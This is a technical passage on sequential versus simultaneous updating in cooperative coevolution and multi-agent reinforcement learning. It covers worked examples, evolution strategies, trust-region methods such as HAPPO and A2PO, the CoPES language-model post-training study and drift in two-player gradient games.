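If both staircases lead to the same crossing, the two schedules reach the same point. In the two-number example with c = 0.8, a round of turns multiplies the distance to the optimum by 0.64 and a simultaneous round multiplies it by 0.8, so two simultaneous rounds make as much progress as one round of turns. With one machine per population, two simultaneous rounds also take as long as one round of turns, but they use twice as many evaluations because they compute a second staircase that the search does not need.

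If the staircases lead to different crossings, simultaneous updating fails. Consider a function with two peaks:

F(x, y) = the larger of 10 − (x − 2)² − (y − 2)² and 12 − (x − 8)² − (y − 8)²

The best x is 2 when y is below about 4.83 and 8 when y is above it, and the same rule gives the best y. From (3, 6), where F is −7, full best responses lead to these pairs and scores:

| Round | In turn, x first | In turn, y first | Simultaneous |
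|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (8, 8): 12 | (2, 2): 10 | (8, 2): −24 |
| 2 | (8, 8): 12 | (2, 2): 10 | (2, 8): −24 |
| 3 | (8, 8): 12 | (2, 2): 10 | (8, 2): −24 |

The simultaneous search keeps combining the x of one peak with the y of the other forever, much as it did from some starting cells of the climbing game. Sequential updates always reach a peak here, but which one depends on the order of updates.

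Real populations seldom jump straight to a best response. If offspring differ only slightly from their parents, populations that start at (3, 6) climb the nearer peak and end at (2, 2) under both schedules. They avoid the swapping but miss the higher peak reached under one of the update orders. With small mutations, the outcome therefore depends less on the schedule and more on the starting population.

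Duan and colleagues plotted the agent-by-agent optima of four functions of two variables. Three have only one such optimum, which is also the best solution. Coevolution converges to it rapidly when the variables interact weakly and slowly when they interact strongly. The fourth function is convex with a kink and has a continuous line of agent-by-agent optima, so coevolution can stop at an inferior one, as it can on the diagonal-kink function discussed earlier.

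Whether such traps exist also depends on how the trainer splits the solution. A function of 25 variables can be divided into blocks in about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ ways, and Duan and colleagues warn that any division may leave the search in an inferior optimum. They therefore run searches over single blocks alongside searches over all the variables, and pool the information gained after each short period. A search over all the variables can make a joint change that the separate populations would reject.

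### Eight schemes with a million trials each

Luke and colleagues ran the largest direct comparison of update schedules in cooperative coevolution described here. They tested eight schemes on eight problems with 100 variables, using 2 to 100 populations. Three schemes updated the populations in turn, and five updated them in parallel. Each run used one million trials, and they repeated every experiment 100 times.

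No sequential scheme significantly outperformed the parallel schemes on any problem, and in many cases a parallel scheme was significantly better. Luke and colleagues conclude that parallel updating generally equals or beats sequential updating. They cite Popovici and De Jong in support, but if the difference depends on the shape of the best-response curves, it may not favour the same schedule on every problem.

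The winning parallel schemes also had a separate advantage in that they needed fewer trials to score every member. With four populations of five members each, scoring all 20 members with single-best partners takes 20 trials. Shuffling groups the members into five complete solutions, so five trials score all 20. A sequential scheme can't benefit from this, because only one population updates after each batch, and the other populations' scores are out of date by the time their turns come.

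Luke and colleagues reinvested the saved trials in larger populations, more generations or more trials per candidate. With 100 populations, a million trials paid for the following:

| Scheme | Members per population | Generations per population | Scores obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| In turn, single best | 10 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Parallel, single best | 10 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Parallel, shuffled, larger populations | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 million |
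| Parallel, shuffled, more generations | 10 | 100,000 | 100 million |
| Parallel, shuffled, more trials | 10 | 1,000 | 100 million |

The two single-best schemes provide the fairest test of update order, because they have the same populations, generations and number of scores. They led on the two easiest problems, maximising the sum and maximising the median of the variables. Neither did well on the other six. This comparison gives little reason to prefer either order.

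Shuffling with larger populations performed best on four of the harder problems at every number of populations tested. Two of these, the Rastrigin and Schwefel functions, are sums of one-variable terms, so each population's target stays fixed while the others evolve. Better handling of non-stationarity therefore cannot explain shuffling's success on them. Shuffling also beat the parallel single-best scheme, which updates in the same order. The extra scores are a much more likely explanation.

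Sequential shuffling did poorly, as one would expect, since it has the noise of random partners but doesn't reduce the number of trials. The statistical test used a strict threshold of p = 0.00025 to allow for the many comparisons, so it could have missed small differences between the schedules.

The same experiments tested how finely to split the problem. The best scheme for each problem kept improving up to at least 50 populations, even when the variables interacted strongly, while the weaker schemes generally got much worse. Part of this benefit comes from needing fewer trials per candidate, since a shuffled trial scores one candidate from each population. But on the sum and the median, finer splits also helped the sequential single-best scheme, which gets one score per trial regardless of the number of populations.

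When one trial can score every learner, parallel updates need fewer trials, which is a good reason to use them if evaluations take a lot of time or compute. This saving is little evidence of which schedule handles non-stationarity better. Testing that requires comparing the two schedules with the same partners and the same number of scores per candidate.

### Evolution strategies for several learners

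An evolution strategy keeps one current set of parameters, θ, instead of a lasting population. Klijn and Eiben (2021), in *A coevolutionary approach to deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe the basic form. In each generation the trainer draws N random perturbations ε₁, …, ε_N from a normal distribution, scores the policy with parameters θ + σεₖ for each one, and updates:

new θ = old θ + (α / Nσ) Σₖ Fₖεₖ

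Here σ sets the size of the perturbations, α is the step size, and Fₖ is the score of the k-th perturbed policy. The update moves θ towards perturbations that score well. On average, the sum divided by Nσ equals the gradient of a slightly smoothed version of F.

With several learners, the trainer perturbs all the policies, scores them together, and updates each learner from its own perturbations. In the two-number example, starting from x = y = 10, four joint trials with perturbations of size 1 give:

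| Change in x | Change in y | F |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | −24.2 |
| +1 | −1 | −21.8 |
| −1 | +1 | −21.8 |
| −1 | −1 | −16.2 |

Averaging F times the change in x over the four trials gives −2, the true slope in x. The same trials also give the slope in y, which is −2. If the learners share one fitness, this is the same update that a single evolution strategy would make on all the parameters together. The results for small simultaneous gradient steps therefore apply, including the limit on step size.

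One might expect joint perturbation to save trials here too, but testing x alone takes two trials and testing y alone takes another two. The partners' perturbations add noise to every score, which uses up most of the gain. Suppose n learners have d parameters each, F is nearly linear over the range of the perturbations, all its slopes have size g, and the trainer subtracts the average score. The variance of each estimated slope is then:

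- all learners perturbed together in N trials: (nd + 1)g² / N
- one learner perturbed at a time, with N/n trials each: (nd + n)g² / N

With ten learners and one parameter each, the numerators are 11g² and 20g², so joint perturbation has a clear advantage. With 1,000 parameters each, the numerators are 10,001g² and 10,010g², and the advantage almost disappears.

Joint trials help more when the task is noisy, for example because of random starting positions. If the trainer perturbs one learner at a time, each learner gets only 1/n of the trials, so the variance from this noise is n times as large at the same σ. A trainer can measure the noise by scoring the same unperturbed policies repeatedly. If those scores vary nearly as much as the scores of perturbed policies, sharing trials among all learners is worthwhile.

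Klijn and Eiben instead use a policy's last k parents as its partners. Their method trains one policy for games with two identical agents, and scores each perturbed version by its average result against those parents. The scores are comparable because every version meets the same opponents. Each update replaces only one of the k opponents, so the learner's environment changes gradually. A larger k slows this change further but requires more games per score. In a cooperative team, however, the learner would partly adapt to teammates that no longer exist.

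### Weighting samples by the partners' density

The natural co-evolutionary strategy in *Cooperative guidance of multiple missiles* perturbs and updates all the policies together and rescales the gradient estimates to reduce the bias from neighbouring populations. It weights each sample by the probability density of the partners' perturbed parameters, so samples in which the partners stay close to their current policies count more.

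The partners' perturbations already come from that density, so likely values already appear more often. Weighting by the density counts their likelihood twice. For one partner parameter with normal noise of variance σ², the result is proportional to:

density × density ∝ exp(−ε²/2σ²) × exp(−ε²/2σ²) = exp(−ε²/σ²)

This is again a normal curve, with variance σ²/2, so the weighting has the same average effect as halving the variance of the partners' perturbations.

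The weighting can make an estimate more faithful to the partners' current policies, but only if their noise biases the estimate. In the two-number example it doesn't, because the slope in x is −x + cy, and when y varies symmetrically around its current value, the average slope is the same whatever the variance. A bias appears only if the slope in x depends nonlinearly on y. The weighting also doesn't address the moves that the partners make after the update, which cause the non-stationarity between generations.

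It has a high cost in samples. When samples have unequal weights w, the effective sample size is about (Σw)² / Σw². For one normally distributed partner parameter, weighting by density reduces it to √3/2, or about 0.87, of the original number. Each further parameter multiplies it by 0.87 again:

| Partner parameters | Share of the sample that remains effective |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87% |
| 10 | 24% |
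| 50 | 0.08% |
| 100 | 0.00006% |

Even a small network with three inputs, two hidden layers of ten units and two outputs has 150 weights. With partners of that size, a single sample would carry nearly all the weight in any batch of practical size, and the update would follow that sample's perturbation almost regardless of its quality. Smaller perturbations do not help, because the loss is the same for every σ.

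Weighting by the density also changes the step length. Each partner parameter contributes a factor of about 0.28/σ to the average weight, so with σ = 0.1 and ten parameters the weights multiply the update by roughly 30,000 unless the trainer normalises them. A simpler way to remove the partners' noise is to perturb one learner at a time while the others keep their current policies, then apply all the updates together.

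The paper's case for simultaneous evolution rests on its argument about broken optima. The simulations it presents as evidence of superiority test a complete system that combines simultaneous evolution with the weighting, an adaptive learning rate and a conventional control rule, so they cannot show that the update order helped. A test of the order would change only whether the populations evolve together or in turn, and keep the other three parts and the number of trials the same.

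### Evolving the parameters of a language model

In August 2026, Wang, Liu and colleagues used cooperative coevolution to train a language model with four billion parameters to solve mathematics problems with a search tool and a Python interpreter (*Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training*). Their method, CoPES, has only one agent and coevolves blocks of its parameters, which all share the same reward.

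At every step, CoPES divides the parameters at random into four blocks and tests ten perturbations of each block while the other blocks keep their current values. It puts all 40 rewards on a common scale, estimates a direction for each block, and then updates all the blocks simultaneously. Because it perturbs each block separately, one block's noise does not affect another block's scores. Redrawing the blocks at every step prevents any two parameters from staying in different blocks permanently.

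Wang, Liu and colleagues compared CoPES with a standard evolution strategy and with GRPO, a widely used gradient-based method. After 16 steps, CoPES had achieved 92 per cent of GRPO's improvement in validation accuracy, against 67 per cent for the standard strategy. CoPES used an estimated 69 GPU-hours, and GRPO used 79. Neither evolutionary method has to store the intermediate values needed to compute gradients, so both can run on a single 24-gigabyte GPU. With the same context length, GRPO ran out of memory on four 48-gigabyte GPUs and needed eight.

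Part of the gain over the standard strategy comes from longer steps. CoPES multiplies the noise in each block by √K, where K is the number of blocks, to keep the total size of a perturbation constant. Each reward then responds √K times as strongly to the parameters in its block, but the spread of the pooled rewards stays about the same. As long as the reward is nearly linear, the average update and its random error are therefore both √K times as large as in the standard strategy. With four blocks, this is equivalent to doubling the step size.

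The study includes a standard strategy with a doubled step size, which makes it possible to see how much this explains. These are the percentages of problems solved at the first attempt after 16 steps:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GSM8K | MATH test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard strategy | 31.3 | 44.5 | 46.9 | 80.4 |
| Standard strategy, doubled step | 33.3 | 48.4 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| CoPES | 38.4 | 52.8 | 92.6 | 90.2 |

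Doubling the step accounts for about 90 per cent of the gain on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 80 per cent on the MATH test set. On the two AIME sets, which contain 30 competition problems each, it accounts for 28 and 47 per cent. CoPES remains ahead by two to five points on every benchmark, so the blocks themselves may also help. Eight blocks gave no further improvement overall, possibly because the steps, at about 2.8 times the standard length, were becoming too long.

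The main ablations vary the number of blocks, the scaling of rewards, the size of the perturbations and the step size. None of them updates the blocks in turn, so they do not test whether simultaneous updating contributes to the gain. On a single GPU, updating after every ten perturbations would take little extra time, because the GPU already has to test them one after another. But it would rule out the common reward scale, which requires all 40 results before the first update. Scaling each block's rewards separately lowered performance by 0.6 to 2 percentage points in the study, so accounting for the blocks already changed would have to improve performance by at least that much to be worthwhile.

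## Policy-gradient teams and correcting for teammates who have just changed

Two cars approach a junction from different roads. The team scores 1 if exactly one car goes and 0 if both go or both yield. If the first car goes with probability p and the second with probability q, the expected score is:

F(p, q) = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

At p = q = 0.4, the score is 0.48. Going earns a car 0.6 on average and yielding earns it 0.4, so each car would gain by going more often. If both switch to always going, they collide every time and the score falls to 0. If the first car switches before the second updates, the score rises to 0.6. The second car then does best to yield every time, which raises the score to 1. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021) mention a similar junction in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* to show that actions which are safe separately can be dangerous together.

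Small equal steps prevent the collision but, as in the earlier matching game, they stall with both probabilities and the score at 0.5. Limiting the length of each step doesn't help either. Suppose each learner moves its probability by 0.08 in the direction that looks better. Learners that start at 0.4 and update simultaneously go to 0.48, then alternate between 0.56 and 0.48 forever. Starting them at 0.41 and 0.40 doesn't help, because both still cross 0.5 together. If they update in turn, the second learner turns back in the second round because the first has already reached 0.56. By the eighth round, one car always goes and the other always yields.

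Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy along the estimated gradient of its score. When learners update in turn, collecting a fresh batch of experience for each one requires a lot of sampling, so several of these methods use one batch for all learners and correct it for the policy changes that teammates have already made.

### Reweighting a shared batch

Suppose the cars play 100 rounds at p = q = 0.4 and every outcome occurs exactly as often as expected. The first learner then switches to always going. The second can still use the old records if it weights each one by the new probability of the first learner's action divided by the old probability. That ratio is 1/0.4 = 2.5 for "go" and 0/0.6 = 0 for "yield":

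| First car | Second car | Rounds | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Go | 16 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Go | Yield | 24 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Yield | Go | 24 | 1 | 0 |
| Yield | Yield | 36 | 0 | 0 |

Without the weights, the second learner averages 24/40 = 0.6 for going and 24/60 = 0.4 for yielding, so it goes and causes a collision. With the weights, going averages 0 and yielding averages 24 × 2.5/60 = 1. These are its true scores against the changed partner, and it gets them without further play, but 60 of the 100 rounds no longer count.

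### Splitting the team's advantage

The advantage of a joint action is the long-run reward the team expects if it takes that action now and then follows its current policies, minus what it expects from following those policies throughout. In the junction game, the advantage of one car going and the other yielding is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52.

Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, base their method on an identity that splits this advantage into one term per agent:

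A(s, a₁, …, aₙ) = A₁(s, a₁) + A₂(s, a₁, a₂) + … + Aₙ(s, a₁, …, aₙ)

Each term is the change in expected reward when one more agent's action becomes known, averaged over the later agents' actions. The intermediate values cancel in the sum, so the identity holds in any cooperative game with a shared reward and for any order of agents. Unlike value decomposition, it doesn't require the team's value function to have a special form.

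When the first car goes, the expected score rises from 0.48 to 0.6, so A₁ is 0.12. If the second car then yields, A₂ is 0.4 and the total is 0.52. If it goes, A₂ is −0.6 and the total is −0.48. Learners that update simultaneously each credit going with 0.12, so together they predict a gain of 0.24 from both cars going, which actually lowers the expected score by 0.48.

### The sequential trust-region scheme

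In a task with many states, reweighting the actions is not enough. When agents change their policies, the team also visits different states, while the batch contains only states that the old policies reached. A trust region is a limit on how far a policy may move in one update, which keeps this second error small. The scheme of Kuba and colleagues works as follows:

1. Compute the advantage of every joint action under the current policies.
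2. Put the agents in a random order.
3. Let the first agent choose the policy with the highest expected advantage, minus a penalty for changing.
4. Let each later agent do the same, with its predecessors' new policies already in place.

The penalty is C times the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence in any state between the agent's old and new policies. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The coefficient is C = 4γM/(1 − γ)², where M is the size of the largest advantage.

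Each agent can always keep its old policy, which adds zero to the guaranteed gain, so the best choice never adds less than zero and the team's expected return never falls. The basic proof for agents that take turns and share a fitness function is similar. If every update order also has a fixed chance of being drawn, the joint policies approach one or more Nash equilibria, which may be worse than others. The proof assumes that states and actions are finite, agents observe the full state, every action keeps a minimum probability, and both the advantages and the maximisation are exact.

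The penalty makes the literal scheme impractical. If the cars play the junction game repeatedly with γ = 0.99, C is about 20,600, and the first learner's best update raises p from 0.4 to only about 0.4002.

Kuba and colleagues therefore derive two practical versions. Heterogeneous-agent trust region policy optimisation (HATRPO) replaces the penalty with a limit on the average divergence over sampled states. Heterogeneous-agent proximal policy optimisation (HAPPO) uses PPO's clipping rule, which removes an agent's incentive to push the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Both multiply the estimated advantage by the product of the predecessors' ratios, as in the table above. Because both estimate advantages with a neural network and maximise only approximately, using gradient-based steps, the guarantee does not strictly apply to a training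 run.

*Heterogeneous-Agent Mirror Learning* (2022) shows that both objectives belong to a wider family with the same guarantees, so they are more than approximations to the original scheme. Zhong and colleagues develop this result by proving that the team's return cannot fall if no agent's update lowers its penalised expected advantage in any state, given its predecessors' new policies. This removes the need for the very large C, but the proof still assumes exact advantages and full maximisation. Gu and colleagues extend the sequential scheme to tasks with safety limits, where each agent must also keep its predicted costs below a threshold.

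### Two ways to lose the correction

A trainer should check that an implementation includes the predecessors' ratios. *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization for Power Distribution System Restoration* (2025) describes HAPPO as updating agents in sequence, but its printed objective contains only the agent's own ratio. On a shared batch, that formula would amount to simultaneous updating, so the second car in the junction example would still decide to go because its update would ignore the first car's change.

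Shared parameters cause a subtler fault. *Improving monotonic optimization in heterogeneous multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) considers teams in which some agents share a network. Updating one of these agents also changes the others, so by the time their turns come, their "old" policies are no longer the ones that produced the batch, and the ratios are wrong. The remedy that follows most directly from the theory is to give each agent its own network, or to treat all agents that share a network as one learner.

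### Agent-by-agent policy optimisation

HAPPO's ratios correct for what teammates do in the current state, but the long-run part of the advantage still comes from the old policies, as if teammates would return to them at the next step. *Order Matters*, by Wang and colleagues, shows that HAPPO therefore guarantees improvement only for the team's full round of updates, and one agent's update may undo part of an earlier agent's gain.

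Their algorithm, agent-by-agent policy optimisation (A2PO), also corrects the later steps:

A ≈ δ₀ + γw₁δ₁ + γ²w₁w₂δ₂ + …

Here δ is the prediction error at each step, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. Each weight w is a constant λ times the smaller of 1 and the predecessors' probability ratio at that step, so the weights can cut a record's influence short but never increase it. Suppose the cars meet at two junctions in a row and the first car now always goes. If it yielded at the second junction in an old record, the weight there is 0 and the rest of that record has no effect. If it went, the ratio is 2.5 but counts as 1.

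Order matters in A2PO because each agent has to adapt to the changes made by the agents updated before it. Wang and colleagues therefore give earlier agents a narrower clipping range. With four agents, a base range of 0.2 and an adjustment setting of 0.5, the ranges are 0.125, 0.15, 0.175 and 0.2. A2PO also alternates between picking the next agent at random and picking the one whose expected advantages are largest in absolute size, since that agent has the most to gain from an update. This mixed rule did best on all the tasks in their comparison of orders.

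The evidence on update order is less clear elsewhere. Kuba and colleagues' convergence proof requires random orders, and Zhong and colleagues describe them as crucial to HAPPO's performance. Le and Ta's *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) found little difference between fixed and random orders on two simulated-robot tasks. In *SeeUPO* (2026), where agents act one after another, random update orders failed, while the order of acting and its reverse both respected the structure of the task. A random order is a sensible default for agents that act at the same time, but not for agents that act in sequence.

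### When the ratios multiply

An agent late in the update order has to multiply the ratios of all its predecessors. If they act independently and each ratio has variance v, the product of k ratios has variance (1 + v)ᵏ − 1. The jump from 0.4 to 1 at the junction gives v = 1.5, so five such predecessors give a variance of about 97, and only about one record in 100 has a nonzero weight. Smaller changes greatly reduce the variance. If each predecessor moves from 0.4 to 0.48, v is 0.027, and 16 of them give a variance of only about 0.5.

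Le and Ta measured the problem in HAPPO on simulated robots whose joints are separate agents. On several tasks with six or eight agents, the variance of the weighted advantage peaked at about 10 to 100 times its value for the first agent in the update order. On a humanoid with 17 agents, it exceeded a million times that value.

The proposed solution caps the product of the predecessors' ratios at 1, so the variance no longer grows with the number of agents. The method needs no extra setting. It provably approaches a Nash equilibrium, with an error that shrinks as 1/√K after K iterations, though the proof again concerns an idealised version with exact advantages.

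The cap introduces a bias that can push an agent in the wrong direction. Suppose the first car's probability of going rises from 0.4 to 0.55. The correct weights are 1.375 for "go" and 0.75 for "yield". Yielding then scores 0.55 for the second car and going scores 0.45, so it should yield. The cap cuts the first weight to 1, which lowers the estimated score for yielding to 0.40, so the second car goes more often. With the cap, yielding scores higher only once the first car's probability of going exceeds 0.6, instead of 0.5. Le and Ta's improvement bound includes a term for this bias, which becomes small when policy changes are small. The next batch also shows the first car's new behaviour without weights.

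Wu, Ye and colleagues had already warned in *Coordinated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2021) that the variance grows exponentially with the number of agents. They clip the product of the teammates' ratios to a narrow range around 1 before PPO's usual clip, and A2PO adopts the same idea. This too trades accuracy for stability. For example, with a range of 0.9 to 1.1, the second car's policy would keep moving towards "go" for the rest of the batch, however far the first car's policy had moved.

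### Simultaneous PPO

Independent PPO (IPPO) and multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) update all agents together and clip each agent's probability ratio separately. IPPO estimates advantages from an agent's own observations, while MAPPO uses information about the whole team during training. In both methods, all agents usually share one network.

At the junction, sharing a network limits the cars more than the update schedule does. If both cars must use the same probability, the score cannot exceed 0.5 under any schedule. Kuba and colleagues prove a general form of this result for a game where two halves of a team must choose opposite actions. With n agents, the best shared policy achieves 2/2ⁿ of the best possible reward, or half for two agents and 0.2 per cent for ten. Telling the network which agent it is controlling removes this limit, although Zhong and colleagues report that agents with different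 roles may still interfere with one another's learning.

Agents with separate networks and separate trust regions can still make conflicting updates. In another example from Kuba and colleagues, two agents draw numbers from normal distributions with means −0.25 and 0.25 and earn the product of the two numbers. Each agent's trust region lets its mean move by up to 1. If both agents move as far as they can simultaneously, the expected reward falls from −0.06 to −0.56. If they take turns, it rises to 0.94.

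Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, argue that IPPO and MAPPO also improve steadily if the total policy change across all agents stays small. They recommend dividing the allowed change by the number of agents, n. But at the usual values of the discount factor γ, their theorem cannot guarantee any improvement. If α is the total policy change and M is the largest advantage, the predicted gains add up to at most 2αM, and the theorem subtracts 2nγαM/(1 − γ) to allow for error. With five agents and γ = 0.99, the subtracted term is 495 times the largest possible predicted gain, however small the policy change is.

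Wang and colleagues derive error allowances for several methods on a common basis. The table evaluates them for five agents, γ = 0.99 and a largest advantage of 1. CoPPO is the method of Wu and colleagues, and the policy change is the largest shift in an agent's action probabilities in any state:

| Policy change per agent | Largest predicted gain | MAPPO | CoPPO and HAPPO | A2PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
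| 0.01 | 10 | 20 | 16.6 | 14.2 |
| 0.0005 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

An update is guaranteed to help only if its predicted gain exceeds the allowance. MAPPO's allowance is always twice the largest gain, so this bound never guarantees improvement. As steps get smaller, the other allowances shrink faster than the gain, so their bounds can guarantee improvement for very small steps. A2PO's figure leaves out the error of its own correction, which could cancel its lead. Small enough simultaneous steps do raise a shared fitness, so MAPPO's lack of a guarantee reflects a loose bound and doesn't prove that its updates fail.

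CoPPO updates its agents simultaneously, yet it has the same allowance as HAPPO, which updates them in turn. CoPPO makes several passes over each batch, and on every pass each agent weights its records by how much all its teammates' policies have changed so far. The better bound therefore comes from accounting for teammates' changes, which a simultaneous method can also do.

Sun and colleagues' experiments support their practical advice better than their theorem does. On StarCraft combat maps, a clipping range of 0.1 gave steadily rising returns and beat wider ranges on all four maps tested. With ranges of 0.5 and 1.0, returns soon stalled, especially with 10 or 27 agents. For teams of that size, they suggest 0.03 to 0.08. A range of 0.01 was too small to make progress with five or eight agents. Clipping is only a soft limit, since ratios exceeded 1.2 even with a range of 0.1. Clipping the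 product of all the agents' ratios worked better than clipping each ratio separately, even with 27 agents.

### Head-to-head results

The widest comparisons date from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest as scores, but they help to separate the effect of turns from that of correction. Wang and colleagues tested four methods on nine StarCraft maps and in five-a-side simulated football:

| Method | Update | Corrects for teammates' changes | Average StarCraft win rate | Football goals |
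|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | Simultaneous | No | 88.7% | 1.95 |
| CoPPO | Simultaneous | Yes | 90.5% | 4.42 |
| HAPPO | In turn | Current step | 81.9% | 2.68 |
| A2PO | In turn | Current and later steps | 96.9% | 9.01 |

Updating agents in turn was not enough on its own to outperform simultaneous updates. HAPPO, which updates agents in turn, did worse than both simultaneous methods on StarCraft and scored fewer goals than CoPPO in football, although the football results varied widely between runs. Adding A2PO's correction for later steps improved HAPPO significantly, but a similar correction did not generally improve the two simultaneous methods. A2PO also matched or beat a version of PPO that collected fresh data for every agent's turn, so its correction made up for the performance that sharing one batch would otherwise have lost.

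HAPPO's poor StarCraft average probably owes something to shared networks, which all four methods used on those maps. Zhong and colleagues gave HAPPO separate networks and MAPPO a shared one. The two studies have four of the hardest maps in common:

| Map | HAPPO, shared | MAPPO in the same study | HAPPO, separate | MAPPO in the same study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMM2 | 51.6% | 90.6% | 88.8% | 93.8% |
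| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 37.5% | 82.8% | 66.2% | 70.0% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 90.6% | 93.8% | 76.6% | 80.0% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 87.5% | 87.5% | 76.2% | 85.0% |

On the first two maps, where teams mix unit types, HAPPO trails MAPPO by 39 and 45 points with a shared network but by only 5 and 4 with separate networks. On the other two maps, where teams are uniform, separate networks bring no such benefit. The studies also differ in other settings, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

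On the 15 StarCraft maps in the study by Zhong and colleagues, HAPPO beat MAPPO on five and lost on ten, while HATRPO won seven, lost six and tied two. HAPPO did better than MAPPO in five football exercises, with its largest lead in a hard counterattack (88.1 against 77.4 per cent). The 17-agent humanoid also learned to walk with HAPPO, while MAPPO failed completely. But MAPPO's agents shared a network in the football and humanoid tests, so these results do not isolate the effect of updating agents in turn. The study's cleanest test is on three two-handed manipulation tasks, where both methods used separate networks and HAPPO achieved higher returns on all three.

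In their main comparison, Le and Ta (2026) avoid this confound by giving every agent its own network under all methods. HAPPO with capped ratios did best overall on nine simulated-robot tasks, and capped HATRPO beat ordinary HATRPO on all nine. Capped HAPPO also led on two of three very hard StarCraft maps. MAPPO was slightly ahead on the third, 27m_vs_30m, where ordinary HAPPO became unstable. With half as many parallel environments, capped HAPPO beat ordinary HAPPO on five of six tasks, and with a quarter as many it won on four.

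Most of these comparisons rest on as few as three training runs per method, so small differences are weak evidence. For a team with similar agents and a shared network, MAPPO with a narrow clipping range is a reasonable starting point. Updating agents in turn is easier to justify when they have different roles and separate networks, provided the algorithm corrects for earlier changes and keeps the product of ratios within limits. Training time need not rule out sequential updates for large teams, since Wang and colleagues kept A2PO's training time comparable to that of the other methods by updating agents in blocks.

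## When the learners' interests conflict

The guarantees for trust-region teams rely on a shared reward, which makes a gain for one learner a gain for all. In a zero-sum game, one learner's gain is the other's loss, so their combined score cannot improve, and the trainer usually looks for a Nash equilibrium instead. Programs that learn poker by playing themselves train this way, as do generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones.

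### Two learners pulling on one product

Let one learner control x and try to raise xy, while the other controls y and tries to lower it. The slope in x is y and the slope in y is x, so the only equilibrium is x = y = 0. Simultaneous gradient steps of size η are:

new x = x + ηy

new y = y − ηx

The squared distance from equilibrium after the step is:

(x + ηy)² + (y − ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

The cross terms cancel, so every step multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by √(1 + η²), wherever the learners are. With η = 0.1 the factor is √1.01, and 1,000 steps multiply the distance by 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. Each step follows a straight line at right angles to the radius, so it ends slightly further out instead of staying on a circle around the equilibrium. Smaller steps slow the spiral without stopping it. With η = 0.01, the learners need 10,000 steps to go round the same number of times,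 and the distance still grows by 65 per cent. With a shared fitness, by contrast, a small enough simultaneous step always improves that fitness.

If the learners alternate, the second one responds to the x that the first has just chosen:

new x = x + ηy

new y = y − η(new x)

These steps leave one quantity unchanged:

Q = x² + ηxy + y²

To see this, write X and Y for the new values. Substituting Y = y − ηX into X² + ηXY + Y² gives X² − ηXy + y², and substituting X = x + ηy into that gives Q again. Because xy is never larger in size than half of x² + y², Q always lies between 1 − η/2 and 1 + η/2 times the squared distance. For any η below 2, the distance therefore stays bounded. With η = 0.1, it can never differ by more than about 5 per cent between any two rounds. Starting from (1, 0), the distances are:

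| Rounds | Simultaneous | Alternating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.64 | 1.02 |
| 500 | 12.0 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 144.8 | 0.98 |

Alternating learners don't reach the equilibrium either, but the averages of x and y approach it. Every round changes x by ηy, so the average of y over T rounds is the total change in x divided by ηT. Under alternation x stays bounded, so the average of y shrinks towards zero as T grows. The same argument applies to the average of x. After 1,000 rounds from (1, 0), the averages of x and y are about −0.005 and −0.001. Under simultaneous updates they are −1.10 and 0.93, which is further from equilibrium than the starting point.

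### The drift that each schedule adds

Learners that moved continuously in the xy game would circle at a constant distance forever. Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games*, calculate how finite steps depart from such a path. They look for a slightly different continuous process that matches the actual steps, with an error of order η³ per step. For the xy game, their formulas give these rates of change:

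- simultaneous: y + ηx/2 for x, and −x + ηy/2 for y
- alternating: y + ηx/2 for x, and −x − ηy/2 for y

Both extra terms point outwards under simultaneous updates. Under alternation, the second learner's term points inwards and cancels the first learner's over a full circle. For 1,000 simultaneous steps of size 0.1, the formulas predict growth by a factor of e⁵, about 148, close to the exact 145.

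The theorems cover any two learners with smooth losses, but they ignore higher-order errors and so become unreliable when steps are large. For small enough steps, they can show when the schedule determines whether the learners converge. In an example where x changes at the rate −0.09x + y and y at the rate 0.09y − x, simultaneous steps of size 0.2 diverge and alternating ones converge. The theorems also identify the harmful terms, so the trainer can keep the simultaneous schedule and cancel those terms by adding penalties to the losses. Rosca and colleagues report that this greatly improved simultaneous training of generative adversarial networks.

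The advantage may not carry over to teams. When two learners share a loss and use equal step sizes, the extra term from alternating updates steers the second learner towards places where the first learner's slope is steeper. Rosca and colleagues split a small digit-recognition network into two parts and trained them alternately. The slopes were larger and training was less stable than with simultaneous updates. This is a single experiment, and alternating steps still cannot raise a shared loss if they are small enough. Even so, the experiment is a good reason not to cite results from zero-sum games as evidence about cooperative ones.

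### Momentum and extrapolation

Momentum adds a multiple β of a learner's previous change to its next one. A positive β, the usual choice for minimising a single loss, carries the learner further in the direction it was already going. *Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games* (Feng, Fujii and colleagues, 2025) finds that a negative β can be better when two learners compete. In its continuous-time models of games with payoffs of the form xᵀAy, which include xy, simultaneous updates diverge exponentially for any β and step size, while alternating updates converge exponentially if β is negative and the steps are small enough. Gidel and colleagues had proved the same contrast for discrete updates in 2019.

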